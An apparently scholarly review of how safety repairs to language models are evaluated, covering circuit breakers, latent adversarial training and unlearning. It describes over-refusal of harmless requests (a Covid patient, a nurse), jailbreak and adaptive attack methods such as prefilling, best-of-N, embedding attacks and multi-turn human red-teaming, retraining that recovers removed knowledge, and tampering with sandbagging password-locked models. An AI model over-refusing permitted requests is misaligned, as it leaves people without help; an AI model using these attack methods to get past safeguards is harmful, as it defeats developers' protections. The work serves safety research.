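The two sets of prompts are very different. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *OR-Bench* that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals, because over-refusal mostly affects requests near the border between harmless and harmful. They therefore had a language model write toxic requests and rewrite each one into five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe, which left 80,000 prompts. Their example calculation suggests that around 2% of prompts passing such a filter would actually be toxic, which is far too few to explain a refusal rate of 38.5%.

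Both measurements could be right. If rerouting increased refusals only on borderline requests, and by the same 34.5 points as on OR-Bench, about 12% of WildChat requests would have to be borderline to produce the 4-point rise there (4 ÷ 34.5). WildChat better indicates how often a typical user would meet an unnecessary refusal, while OR-Bench better shows the effect on people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

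Switching from WildChat to OR-Bench affects some models more than others. In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the people behind the check reports repeating the WildChat test and getting results broadly similar to those of Zou and colleagues. The rerouted Llama refused much less than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, but not on OR-Bench, where its refusal rate stood out from those of the other models.

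Lu and colleagues found much the same when they trained their own circuit breakers with added multi-turn conversations. Refusals of harmless prompts from OR-Bench rose from 8.0 to 36.0% in Llama-3-8B, from 1.7 to 34.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.3 to 55.0% in Mistral-7B, while no MMLU score fell by more than 0.7 points. Adding their separation loss reduced the refusal rates to 8.0, 5.3 and 10.3% and kept nearly as much protection against multi-turn attacks, so much of the over-refusal was avoidable. But on another set of harmless prompts, the Llama model trained with this loss still refused 28.7%, about twice as many as the original model.

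### How much of the protection is caution

Some refusals of harmless prompts may not matter much. One commenter on the blog post thought it acceptable for a model to refuse to help install software if the user adds, suspiciously, that it should involve nothing illicit. But the rerouted model also refused to help someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". The mention of lawbreaking seems to trigger this refusal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another commenter noted that the model also refuses French translations of harmful requests and at least one threat phrased as a euphemism.

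Over-refusal also affects how to interpret the attack results, because the easiest way to make a model refuse more attacks is to make it refuse more of all similar requests. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts. If a repair raises both rates together, some of the drop in attack success comes from extra caution, and a developer could have got that part more easily by making the original model more cautious. A fair comparison would set the repairs to refuse equally many borderline requests and then compare attack success. Zou and colleagues matched refusal rates on WildChat when they compared rerouting with probes, so their comparison doesn't show which is more precise on borderline requests.

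Averages can also hide where a repair fails. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) criticises over-refusal benchmarks for scoring each prompt separately, since this cannot show whether a slight rewording changes the model's decision. PatchBench groups its prompts around each failure, but its scores average over the groups. With 50 failures and 20 harmful prompts for each, a correction score of 90% means the model did not refuse 100 prompts. If all 100 belong to the same five failures, the repair missed those five and fully covered the other 45. If they are spread evenly, every failure has two wordings that the model still does not refuse, and a user who tries enough rewordings will find one.

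## Testing a repair against attackers who adapt to it

A repair that passes a benchmark of nearby requests can still fail against a persistent attacker. The attacker uses each reply to choose the next input, whereas the benchmark's requests stay the same whatever the model does.

Many tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose search not adapted to the defence. The listed attacks worked against earlier models, and developers of a new defence can train on them or tune its settings until they fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, with an attack chosen for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences protect agents against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in the data an agent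 reads. A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded over 95% of the time.

A list of attacks collected on one model can also miss the weaknesses of another. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose attacks on one model often transferred poorly to others. In a 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, lead author on the circuit breaker paper, similarly argues that current benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks are predefined and don't adapt.

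Automated attackers that adapt can lose variety as they train. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained attackers by reinforcement learning and measured how much of their original variety they kept. After 12 rounds, the score was 0.891 when the defending model was also training, but only 0.496 when it was not. A repaired model usually isn't trained during testing, so surviving one such attacker may only show that it resists a few strategies.

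### Four levels of access

What an attacker can try depends on their access to the model:

1. **Chat only.** The attacker sends messages and reads the replies, as on a public chat site.
2. **Many attempts.** The attacker still sees only replies, but can send thousands of requests automatically.
3. **Control of the start of the answer.** The attacker writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. Some programming interfaces allow this.
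4. **Full access.** The attacker has the weights and can read or change any activation. Everyone has this access to a model with public weights.

Some interfaces also reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens. Nasr and colleagues treat this as a separate level of access because an automated search can use those probabilities.

A repair may hold at one level and fail at a lower one. Rerouting reduced the success of prefilling, a third-level attack, to 3.3% in Llama, but people with only a chat window later jailbroke the same model on about half of the requests they tried. An attacker with full access may not need to search for an input, since deleting the refusal direction can be enough. LAT, as described earlier, yields a more effective direction to delete.

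### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a repair stops 95% of single attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of getting past it at least once.

This calculation assumes that every request is equally easy to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) discusses models in which the chance differs between requests, which can change the result a lot. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 44% of the requests, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

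The attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for a tester who has recorded M attempts at a request, k of them successful. The chance that a random selection of N includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 successes in 100 attempts and N = 20, the result is 68%, slightly above 64% because the selection never picks the same attempt twice. But the paper warns that this is an attacker's real chance only if the recorded attempts were genuinely different. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, sending that text 20 times amounts to one attempt.

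Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 harmful requests, making small random changes to the text. The attack succeeded on 52% of the requests against the rerouted Llama-3-8B, compared with 94% against Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model without the repair. Across the models and kinds of input they tested, they could predict the final success rate from the first 1,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with more attempts, although *Escaping Alignment* disputes the simple power law it relies on.

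Grading errors add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, 100 attempts at one request have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent unchanged requests repeatedly and measured an apparent success rate of 100% when it checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the same kind of test, and 42% in an informal manual review. Hughes and colleagues read every reply their grader flagged, so grading errors should affect their figures less, but they counted partial answers as successes.

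### A better search with the same access

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) described an early re-test of circuit breakers with full access to the models. They repeated the original paper's input embedding attack with the same code, models and grader, but changed two search settings without using more compute. They then also sampled 20 answers per request instead of one.

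| Success of the embedding attack (%) | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Two settings changed | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Two settings changed, 20 answers sampled | 100 | 100 |

They did no further tuning, so the low attack success rates in the original test came largely from a weak search. They checked 20 of the answers by hand and found one false positive. Using a stricter grader, Simko and colleagues later measured a success rate of only 29.3% for an embedding attack on a rerouted Llama, so the exact 100% figure may depend on the grader and the settings.

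This attack requires access that users of a closed model do not have. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models and relevant mostly to models with public weights. The same attack also succeeded on 100% of requests against three models without the repair (Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and an earlier Mistral). The result therefore shows that rerouting gave no measurable protection in a setting where perhaps no defence does, but not that it made the models easier to break. The intermediate rates of 57.2% and 51.7% are still well below the 92.1% and 80.4% that the weaker, original attack achieved on the unrepaired models, so the repair probably made each answer harder to obtain.

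Schwinn and Geisler suggest using such attacks as a sanity check. In other areas of machine learning, attackers who can change a continuous input without limit usually reach a 100% success rate. A low success rate in that setting is therefore a reason to suspect a flaw in the test before crediting the defence.

The original GCG test, which used attack text that anyone can send to a chat model, had a similar weakness. GCG usually searches for text that makes one fixed, agreeable opening likely. A model can begin that way and still finish harmlessly, and a circuit breaker should interrupt this kind of answer. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) kept the search but changed its goal to the expected harmfulness of whole answers, as scored by a judge model. The attack's success rate against the circuit breaker rose from 2% to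 50%. On unrepaired Llama 3 it roughly doubled, so the choice of goal mattered much more for the repaired model.

*Breaking Circuit Breakers* had already reported signs of this problem in 2024. The rerouted Llama was moderately vulnerable when the search aimed for other openings and highly vulnerable when internal activations guided the search. The 50% figure is not settled, however, because Simko and colleagues measured only 13.8% for the same attack on a circuit breaker. Geisler and colleagues let the search use harmful answers obtained in earlier attacks, which may explain part of the gap if Simko and colleagues did not.

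### Thirty minutes in a chat window

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave attackers much less access. Experienced human red teamers (people who test a system by attacking it) used a chat window, with no limit on the number of turns in a conversation. They could choose between three settings for how random the replies were, but could not see the model's internals or token probabilities, or write the start of its answers.

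Red teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each red teamer had at most 30 minutes per request and saw nobody else's attempts. A second person tried if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o then checked every success that the human reviewers had accepted, and rejected about one in nine of those against the rerouted and LAT models.

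Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated single-turn attacks, two of which needed access to the model's weights. They counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked on it. DERTA, the third defence below, trains a model to start refusing at any point in its answer and does not act directly on activations. All the defences used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| | Rerouting | LAT | DERTA |
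|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers (% of requests broken) | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 |
| Any of six automated attacks (%) | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 |
| Average time of a successful human attack (minutes) | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 |

People broke LAT more often than rerouting but took longer to do it. The automated attacks had given almost no indication of the difference in success rates. Both internal repairs held up better than DERTA.

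The people and programs in the table differed in several ways, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of them. People had more turns, more time and better judgment, while some of the programs had access to the model's weights. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons between multi-turn methods, where one may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or simply a larger search budget. More than 91% of the successful human attacks used more than one turn, but Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one turn, so the benefit of the extra turns is unknown. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts for the same harmful aims and found that the multi-turn ones could expose more failures.

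A more important omission is that nobody attacked the unrepaired Llama under the same rules. Rerouting was a substantial improvement if people could have broken the unrepaired model on 95% of requests, but made little difference if the figure was 60%.

### What the single-turn claim leaves out

Zou and colleagues trained on single exchanges and claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. Successful multi-turn attacks don't contradict their measurements, but they do count against the shared-cause hypothesis behind rerouting, which implies that the number of turns before a harmful answer should not matter.

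The human study had no unrepaired model for comparison, but Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Crescendo automatically against both the original Llama and the rerouted one. They used ten harmful aims, with 20 trials for each and up to ten turns per trial. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of trials against the original model and 54.2% against the rerouted one. Two of the ten aims account for nearly two-thirds of the average reduction, and for one aim the rerouted model did worse. With only 20 trials per aim, some of this variation will be chance. The automated scorer's judgements of success also didn't always match the researchers' own, so they carried out by hand the five conversations they analysed in detail.

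The boundary between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is less clear than the original claim suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put a whole successful multi-turn conversation into one prompt, that single prompt generally still defeated the repair. They don't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker also has to supply the model's side of the conversation. An attack that makes harmful text look harmless in the model's activations can mislead both the repair and detectors that read those activations.

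### Tests since 2024

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports the highest success rate against circuit breakers for an attack without access to the model's internals: 100% of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. It saw the defended model's replies and received a score for each attempt. It made 160 attempts at each request, in 32 sessions of five, and the researchers updated it across sessions. They checked the successful attacks by hand, but their main text gives no success rate for the same attacker against an unrepaired model.

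The result applies to circuit breakers, but their explanation for it fits less well. They group the method with defences that train against existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. But rerouting, the training method behind circuit breakers, uses harmful answers and needs no attacks. Its weakness may instead be that those answers appeared in a limited range of situations.

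They add that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new perturbations throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack used in that search. LAT also searches throughout training, but for perturbations to activations. It was not among the 12 defences, but human red teamers had already broken a LAT model more often than the rerouted one, so searching during training is evidently not enough. One possible reason is that LAT's adversary starts from single harmful requests and never reaches the states that a long conversation produces.

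Results for Cygnet, the closed model that had withstood all but one of the original attacks, have changed even more. Li and colleagues attacked it in July and August 2024 through the interface of its maker, Gray Swan, and succeeded on 70.4% of requests. They counted only answers that came before Cygnet's safeguard triggered. Triggering it ends the conversation on the chat site, but an attacker using the interface could continue. Including those later answers raises the rate to 77.5%. Hughes and colleagues later reached 67% with up to 10,000 attempts per request, after adjusting the system prompt.

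In both studies, attacks succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the ordinary rerouted Llama, although the original automated tests had suggested that Cygnet was more robust. The system prompts differed between tests, so this comparison doesn't reliably rank the two models, but it does suggest that the methods Cygnet added to rerouting improved its automated test results more than its protection against these attackers.

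Gray Swan has also run public contests. Its summary of the first (2024) lists 631 participants, 25 models and 100,000 attempts, but can't be used to judge Cygnet because it doesn't break the results down by model. A larger contest in 2025 tested agents rather than internal repairs. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

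More recent work on internal training has begun to include adaptive attackers from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each model it tests, so that a new defence isn't judged by attacks found against an old one. It scores each attacker by its best attempt, even if a later refinement did worse.

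### What a break shows

A successful attack on a repaired model can have several explanations, each requiring a different response. The attacker may have found a new input that reaches the old mechanism without triggering the repair, in which case the repair may need more training examples. The model may have produced the answer through a different mechanism, which requires another repair. Or the original test may have been too weak to find a failure that was there all along, in which case the original claim needs to be corrected.

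Researchers can show fairly easily that a test was weak by keeping the model and the level of access the same and improving only the search. Schwinn and Geisler did this for the embedding attack, and Geisler and colleagues did it for GCG. But neither study shows whether the harmful answers found by the better search came through the old mechanism.

To tell whether an attack uses a different mechanism or just a new input to the old one, someone has to look inside the model while the attack is succeeding. Among the attack studies, Bullwinkel and colleagues come closest to doing this. They found the activations for the harmful answer near those for harmless text, which suggests that the repair never triggered. They also blocked the influence of the model's own earlier replies. In some conversations, this made their classifier rate the final answer as more harmful. In others it changed little,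 so the user's messages probably had most of the effect there. They did not establish which parts of the network produced the answer. Activation patching on the repaired model during a successful attack could locate those parts, which could then be compared with the parts located in the original model. If they are the same, the attack is using the original mechanism through a new input.

The studies by Nasr, Li, Hughes and their colleagues measure only the final answers, so they can't settle this question. Several red teamers in Li's study did say that the rerouted model broke down into gibberish at particular words, and one reported that this could happen even with general questions about medicine. If they are right, the repair was responding partly to vocabulary, and an attacker would need only a new input to get past it. But these are a few people's impressions, and nobody checked them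 against the model's activations.

An attacker who succeeds through repeated attempts may not have found anything new. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced the harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The harmful answer was an unlikely output that appeared after enough attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without removing them, but leaves open whether some of the extra successes from repeated attempts are incoherent text that the grader accepts.

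### Whether a higher cost is enough

Defenders can reply that an imperfect repair is still worth having if it makes attacks take more time or resources. Judging this requires comparing the same attack's success rate with and without the repair. The available comparisons for rerouted models have very different results.

| Attack | Source | Repaired (%) | Unrepaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Zou and colleagues | 3.3 | 84.9 |
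| GCG with the improved goal | Simko and colleagues | 13.8 | 52.5 |
| Up to 10,000 varied attempts | Hughes and colleagues | 52 | 94 (Llama 3.1) |
| Automated multi-turn | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 54.2 | 64.2 |
| Embeddings, 20 answers | Schwinn and Geisler | 100 | 100 (other models) |

Rerouting seems to make some attacks much harder and others hardly any harder. An attacker who knows this and has the necessary access will choose one of the easier attacks, so the protection in practice is closer to the smallest benefit in the table than to the average.

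Nasr and colleagues follow the convention in computer security of assuming an attacker with ample computing power, so they deliberately do not measure how much computing an attack takes. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors isn't secure in the sense that encryption is. They accept that imperfect detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the same is probably true of an imperfect repair.

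Some evidence suggests that hardening a model can increase the effort determined attackers need. *IH-Challenge* (2026) paid 127 remote workers to attack several systems and offered bounties for success. The workers made more attempts per task against a version of GPT-5-Mini trained to resist conflicting instructions than against the ordinary version, and still succeeded less often. That version was hardened by ordinary training rather than an internal repair, but counting attempts and successes would also be a suitable way to test a repair.

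A repair that makes each attempt less likely to succeed helps most when a company also limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten attempts succeeds at least once about 40% of the time, and one who gets a hundred does so more than 99% of the time. The company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, limit them, or suspend an account after several suspicious ones. Nobody can impose such a limit on a model with public weights, because attackers can run it on their own computers.

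Attackers may also need to find a working prompt only once. A prompt that works 20% of the time, like those Hughes and colleagues resent, has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Anyone who is given such a prompt avoids most of the search. Li and colleagues also note that a real attacker usually wants answers to a few harmful requests, rather than 240, and can spend more than 30 minutes on each.

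## Testing whether the removed behaviour can be retrained

Someone who has a model's weights can train it a little further and see whether the removed behaviour comes back, instead of searching for a prompt that gets past the repair. Researchers use the same procedure to find out what a repair did. Suppose a developer makes a model forget a thousand facts, and a tester then trains it on ten of them. If the model can then answer questions about the other 990, it can't have learned those answers from the ten examples, so the knowledge was still in the weights and the repair had only stopped the model from using it.

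If a company keeps the weights private, offers no fine-tuning and never trains the model again, nobody can undo the repair by retraining. The retraining test then shows only whether the model still has hidden knowledge that a jailbreak might reach.

### Facts that nobody could guess from other facts

The difficulty is to choose training examples that don't give away the other answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore built their test from facts that are nearly independent of each other. They illustrate removal with the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Had it been 1949, the model would have learned slightly different weights. A repair has removed the fact only if the repaired weights do not depend on which year was right:

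I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the repair, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They apply an unlearning method to a whole set of facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. The facts include answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of potentially dangerous knowledge, and the years of twentieth-century events.

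The first of the three unlearning methods, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), pushes the model's activations for unwanted texts towards a random vector and leaves those for other texts unchanged. The second trains the model to predict the unwanted facts badly and other text well, and the third trains it on wrong answers.

For facts from pretraining, the retrained models scored at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, in settings where unlearning reduced accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. Even when unlearning with RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

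The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses gets 25%. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned model scored 61.6% after retraining, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 36.6 of the original's 45 points above chance, or 81%.

Deeb and Roger got different results for facts learned in fine-tuning. They taught the model random birth years for invented people, then made it forget them. After RMU, retraining again recovered most of the accuracy, but after the other two methods it recovered less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the information. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried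 only one such dataset. The backdoors that LAT removed may also have been easy to remove for this reason, since they were also added after pretraining.

To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the model. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test also recovered knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but this took a wider search over learning rates and training lengths. A repair that survives one retraining attempt may therefore fail under better-chosen settings.

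A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if a repair hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the rest. The method also doesn't work for general skills such as coding, because training on examples of a skill helps to teach it.

Refusal raises a similar problem. Training on ten harmful answers might teach a model to comply with any request, including requests on new topics, even if the repair had hidden nothing. But the ten answers would not contain the facts needed for the new topics. A tester should therefore check whether the new answers are correct, since an answer full of errors is not evidence that the knowledge survived the repair.

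### Two examples after LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT with much less retraining. They made Zephyr-7B forget documents about biology and cyber security, using RMU or gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. In the versions with LAT, the adversary changed the activations to make that text likely again. The researchers then retrained the models on two examples from the forgotten documents for up to 20 steps and kept the best score from three checks along the way.

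Retraining on two examples raised scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points, though two examples can hardly contain the answers to a thousand test questions. Without LAT, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, compared with 59.9% with LAT.

The individual scores explain some of that difference. The original model scored 0.432 on cyber security and 0.625 on biology, and guessing gives 0.25.

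| | After unlearning | After retraining | Gain | Gap before retraining | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, RMU | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.066 | 0.148 | 45% |
| Cyber, RMU with LAT | 0.244 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.188 | 35% |
| Biology, gradient ascent | 0.374 | 0.630 | 0.256 | 0.251 | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 0.269 | 0.554 | 0.285 | 0.356 | 80% |

On cyber security, the RMU models with and without LAT both regained 0.066. This was a smaller share of the gap for the LAT model only because its lower starting score made the gap larger. On biology, the LAT model regained more than the model without LAT. LAT therefore did not reduce the amount of relearning in these comparisons, but the LAT models still scored lower after retraining, which is of some use to a defender.

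RMU with LAT had also lowered the cyber score to the level of guessing before any retraining. Someone who tested the model only at that point could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to recover knowledge of Harry Potter that Llama-2-7B-chat had been trained to forget. They did this without retraining, for example by asking in Spanish or putting a summary of the books in the prompt. With the summary, the original model's familiarity score was 0.575. Unlearning reduced it to 0.116, and adding latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 0.039, while the MMLU score fell from 0.456 to 0.439. LAT seems to help against this kind of prompting, but the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

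### Editing the place where a fact enters

None of these methods first locates the mechanism it is supposed to change. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether locating the mechanism first makes removal harder to undo. It starts from an account of how models recall facts. When a model processes an athlete's name, early MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract that information and turn it into an answer.

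Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer. The researchers expected such methods to favour the extraction stage, and they mostly did, although tracing also picked out some of the lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. An edit to the extraction stage could leave information about the sport in the residual stream, where another mechanism might still use it.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they trained an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing) or at random. They also trained all the MLPs and, separately, the whole model.

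In one task, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns show how often they still gave the right sport, so lower is better.

| Parts trained | Original wording (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
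| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Edits guided by attribution patching appeared to remove the facts completely when tested in the original wording, but most of the facts came back when the format changed. Editing the lookup stage avoided this. Training the whole model did nearly as well, so using a poor localisation method was much worse than not localising at all.

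For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the right sport for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when they had used causal tracing to choose which parts to edit, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup stage.

This comparison makes localisation look more useful than the full results do. In an appendix, the researchers describe editing random components, all MLPs or the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup edit in the same test. There is good evidence that editing the wrong stage makes knowledge easier to recover, but much weaker evidence that editing the right stage works better than training the whole model.

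The other relearning tests are inconclusive. On CounterFact, a broader set of facts, no edited model relearned more than 7%, which leaves little to compare. When the edit had assigned golf to every athlete in one sport, all the models regained 100%, because retraining on half the basketball players reveals the answer for the rest.

The probe results support the explanation in terms of stages. After edits chosen by tracing methods, probes still recovered the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was lowest after lookup edits, although in Gemma-2-9B some edits made without tracing lowered it about as much.

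Guo and colleagues say their work qualifies Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is a poor guide to where edits succeed, though their own results for causal tracing agree with that finding. They add that an edit can succeed on the original question and still leave the fact available inside the model, so durability has to be tested separately. For jailbreaks, the corresponding choice might be between changing how a model forms harmful content and changing how it decides to refuse, but these experiments involve only simple facts.

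### Where a deleted concept comes back

Retraining can also rebuild a behaviour in a different part of the network. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small language models trained to mark names in text. They ranked all of a model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

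In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the score for marking names (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The deleted concept had been in later layers and reappeared in earlier ones. The neurons that came to represent it had often responded to similar concepts before the deletion, and they still represented some of their old concepts afterwards.

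This experiment shows that the concept moved. A developer who repaired a model, trained it further and then inspected only the original location could find nothing there even though the behaviour had returned elsewhere. The experiment can't show that the knowledge had been hidden, because the retraining data taught the task again in full.

The deletion was also very imprecise. In DistilGPT2, deleting the same number of random neurons did more damage than deleting those ranked highest for the concept, and the model recovered more slowly. Choosing neurons by their activity may therefore have missed many that the task depended on. The model still eventually regained its original score after the random deletion, so recovery did not require losing one particular set of neurons.

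### Recovered answers that nobody could use

Retraining is one of several ways to tamper with a model to see what it can still do. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* cites Che and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* for tests that edit weights or activations. Prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because it shows only what the model will reveal, while tampering should give a more conservative estimate, closer to an upper bound. By the same account, Che and colleagues found that resistance to tampering lies in a low-dimensional space. If so, a few well-chosen attacks may be enough to predict how a model would fare against others.

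The grafting study tampers with the activations of its password-locked models. It finds a direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, then sets every activation's value along that direction to the model's average when the password is present. This edit resembles the single-direction swap used to locate jailbreaks.

In a small Qwen model, the average value along one such direction was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. The ability returned abruptly at roughly +31, about 61% of the way between them. Deleting the direction sets the value to 0, which is below that threshold, and recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy on average. Setting it to +68 recovered nearly all of it. Across 11 models of up to 32 billion parameters, this kind of edit closed 94 to 101% of the accuracy gap, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights.

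The edit stopped working once the researchers had rerouted their models. Fine-tuning also failed, and no method they tried at this stage recovered more than 19% of the gap. A more flexible edit reproduced the unlocked activations quite closely but also restored almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to the rerouting acting again in layers after the edit.

The password still unlocked the ability, so a failed tampering attack doesn't give an upper bound on what the model can do. Fine-tuning might also have done better with a wider search over settings, as it did against RepNoise.

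The result for a rerouted model from another team, Hofstätter and colleagues, depended on how the researchers measured recovery. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost performance when they compared only the model's scores for the possible answer letters, and 94 to 99% when they let the model write the answer. But the text was often incoherent, with an average coherence score of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when the password was present. When they counted only coherent answers, recovery fell to 35%.

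The 89% suggests that most of the knowledge had survived, because the model could still favour the right letter. The 35% is a better guide to what someone could get from the model with this attack, because rerouting is meant to disrupt harmful text as the model writes it, and a single-letter score barely tests that. Ordinary password-locked models did not show this discrepancy. After the edit, they recovered their ability and wrote coherently.

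The scores in the LAT unlearning experiments also come from multiple-choice questions. They are good evidence that the knowledge survived, but they don't show how well the retrained models could explain it. A relearning test of a safety repair should include longer answers and check whether they are coherent and correct.

### Holding refusal in place during later training

Developers who train a repaired model further want to keep the repair, but training for an unrelated purpose can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) studied this in models that improve their reasoning by training on problems and answers they generate themselves. The models refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 70 to 75% after 500 steps.

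The proposed remedy first locates the features that support refusal and then limits how far they can change. The researchers divided the MLP activations into features with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. They traced the features that made refusals more likely on three sets of harmful prompts and kept only those common to all three, between 1.2 and 1.8% of the total. Further training then maximises

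task objective − λ · drift

where drift measures how far the located features have moved from their original values on a set of reference texts. In one approximation, the drift of a single feature f from its original value f₀ is (f − f₀)²/2σ², with σ setting the scale. Doubling the change therefore makes the penalty four times as large, while λ sets how much the penalty counts against better performance on the task.

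| Model and training length | Refusals without anchoring (%) | Refusals with anchoring (%) | Reasoning score without | Reasoning score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85 | 98.47 | 64.72 | 64.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24 | 95.81 | 45.82 | 45.37 |

Refusals also stayed above 95% in the main experiments on three smaller models. Adding a safety reward to training preserved less of the refusal behaviour and reduced the gains in reasoning.

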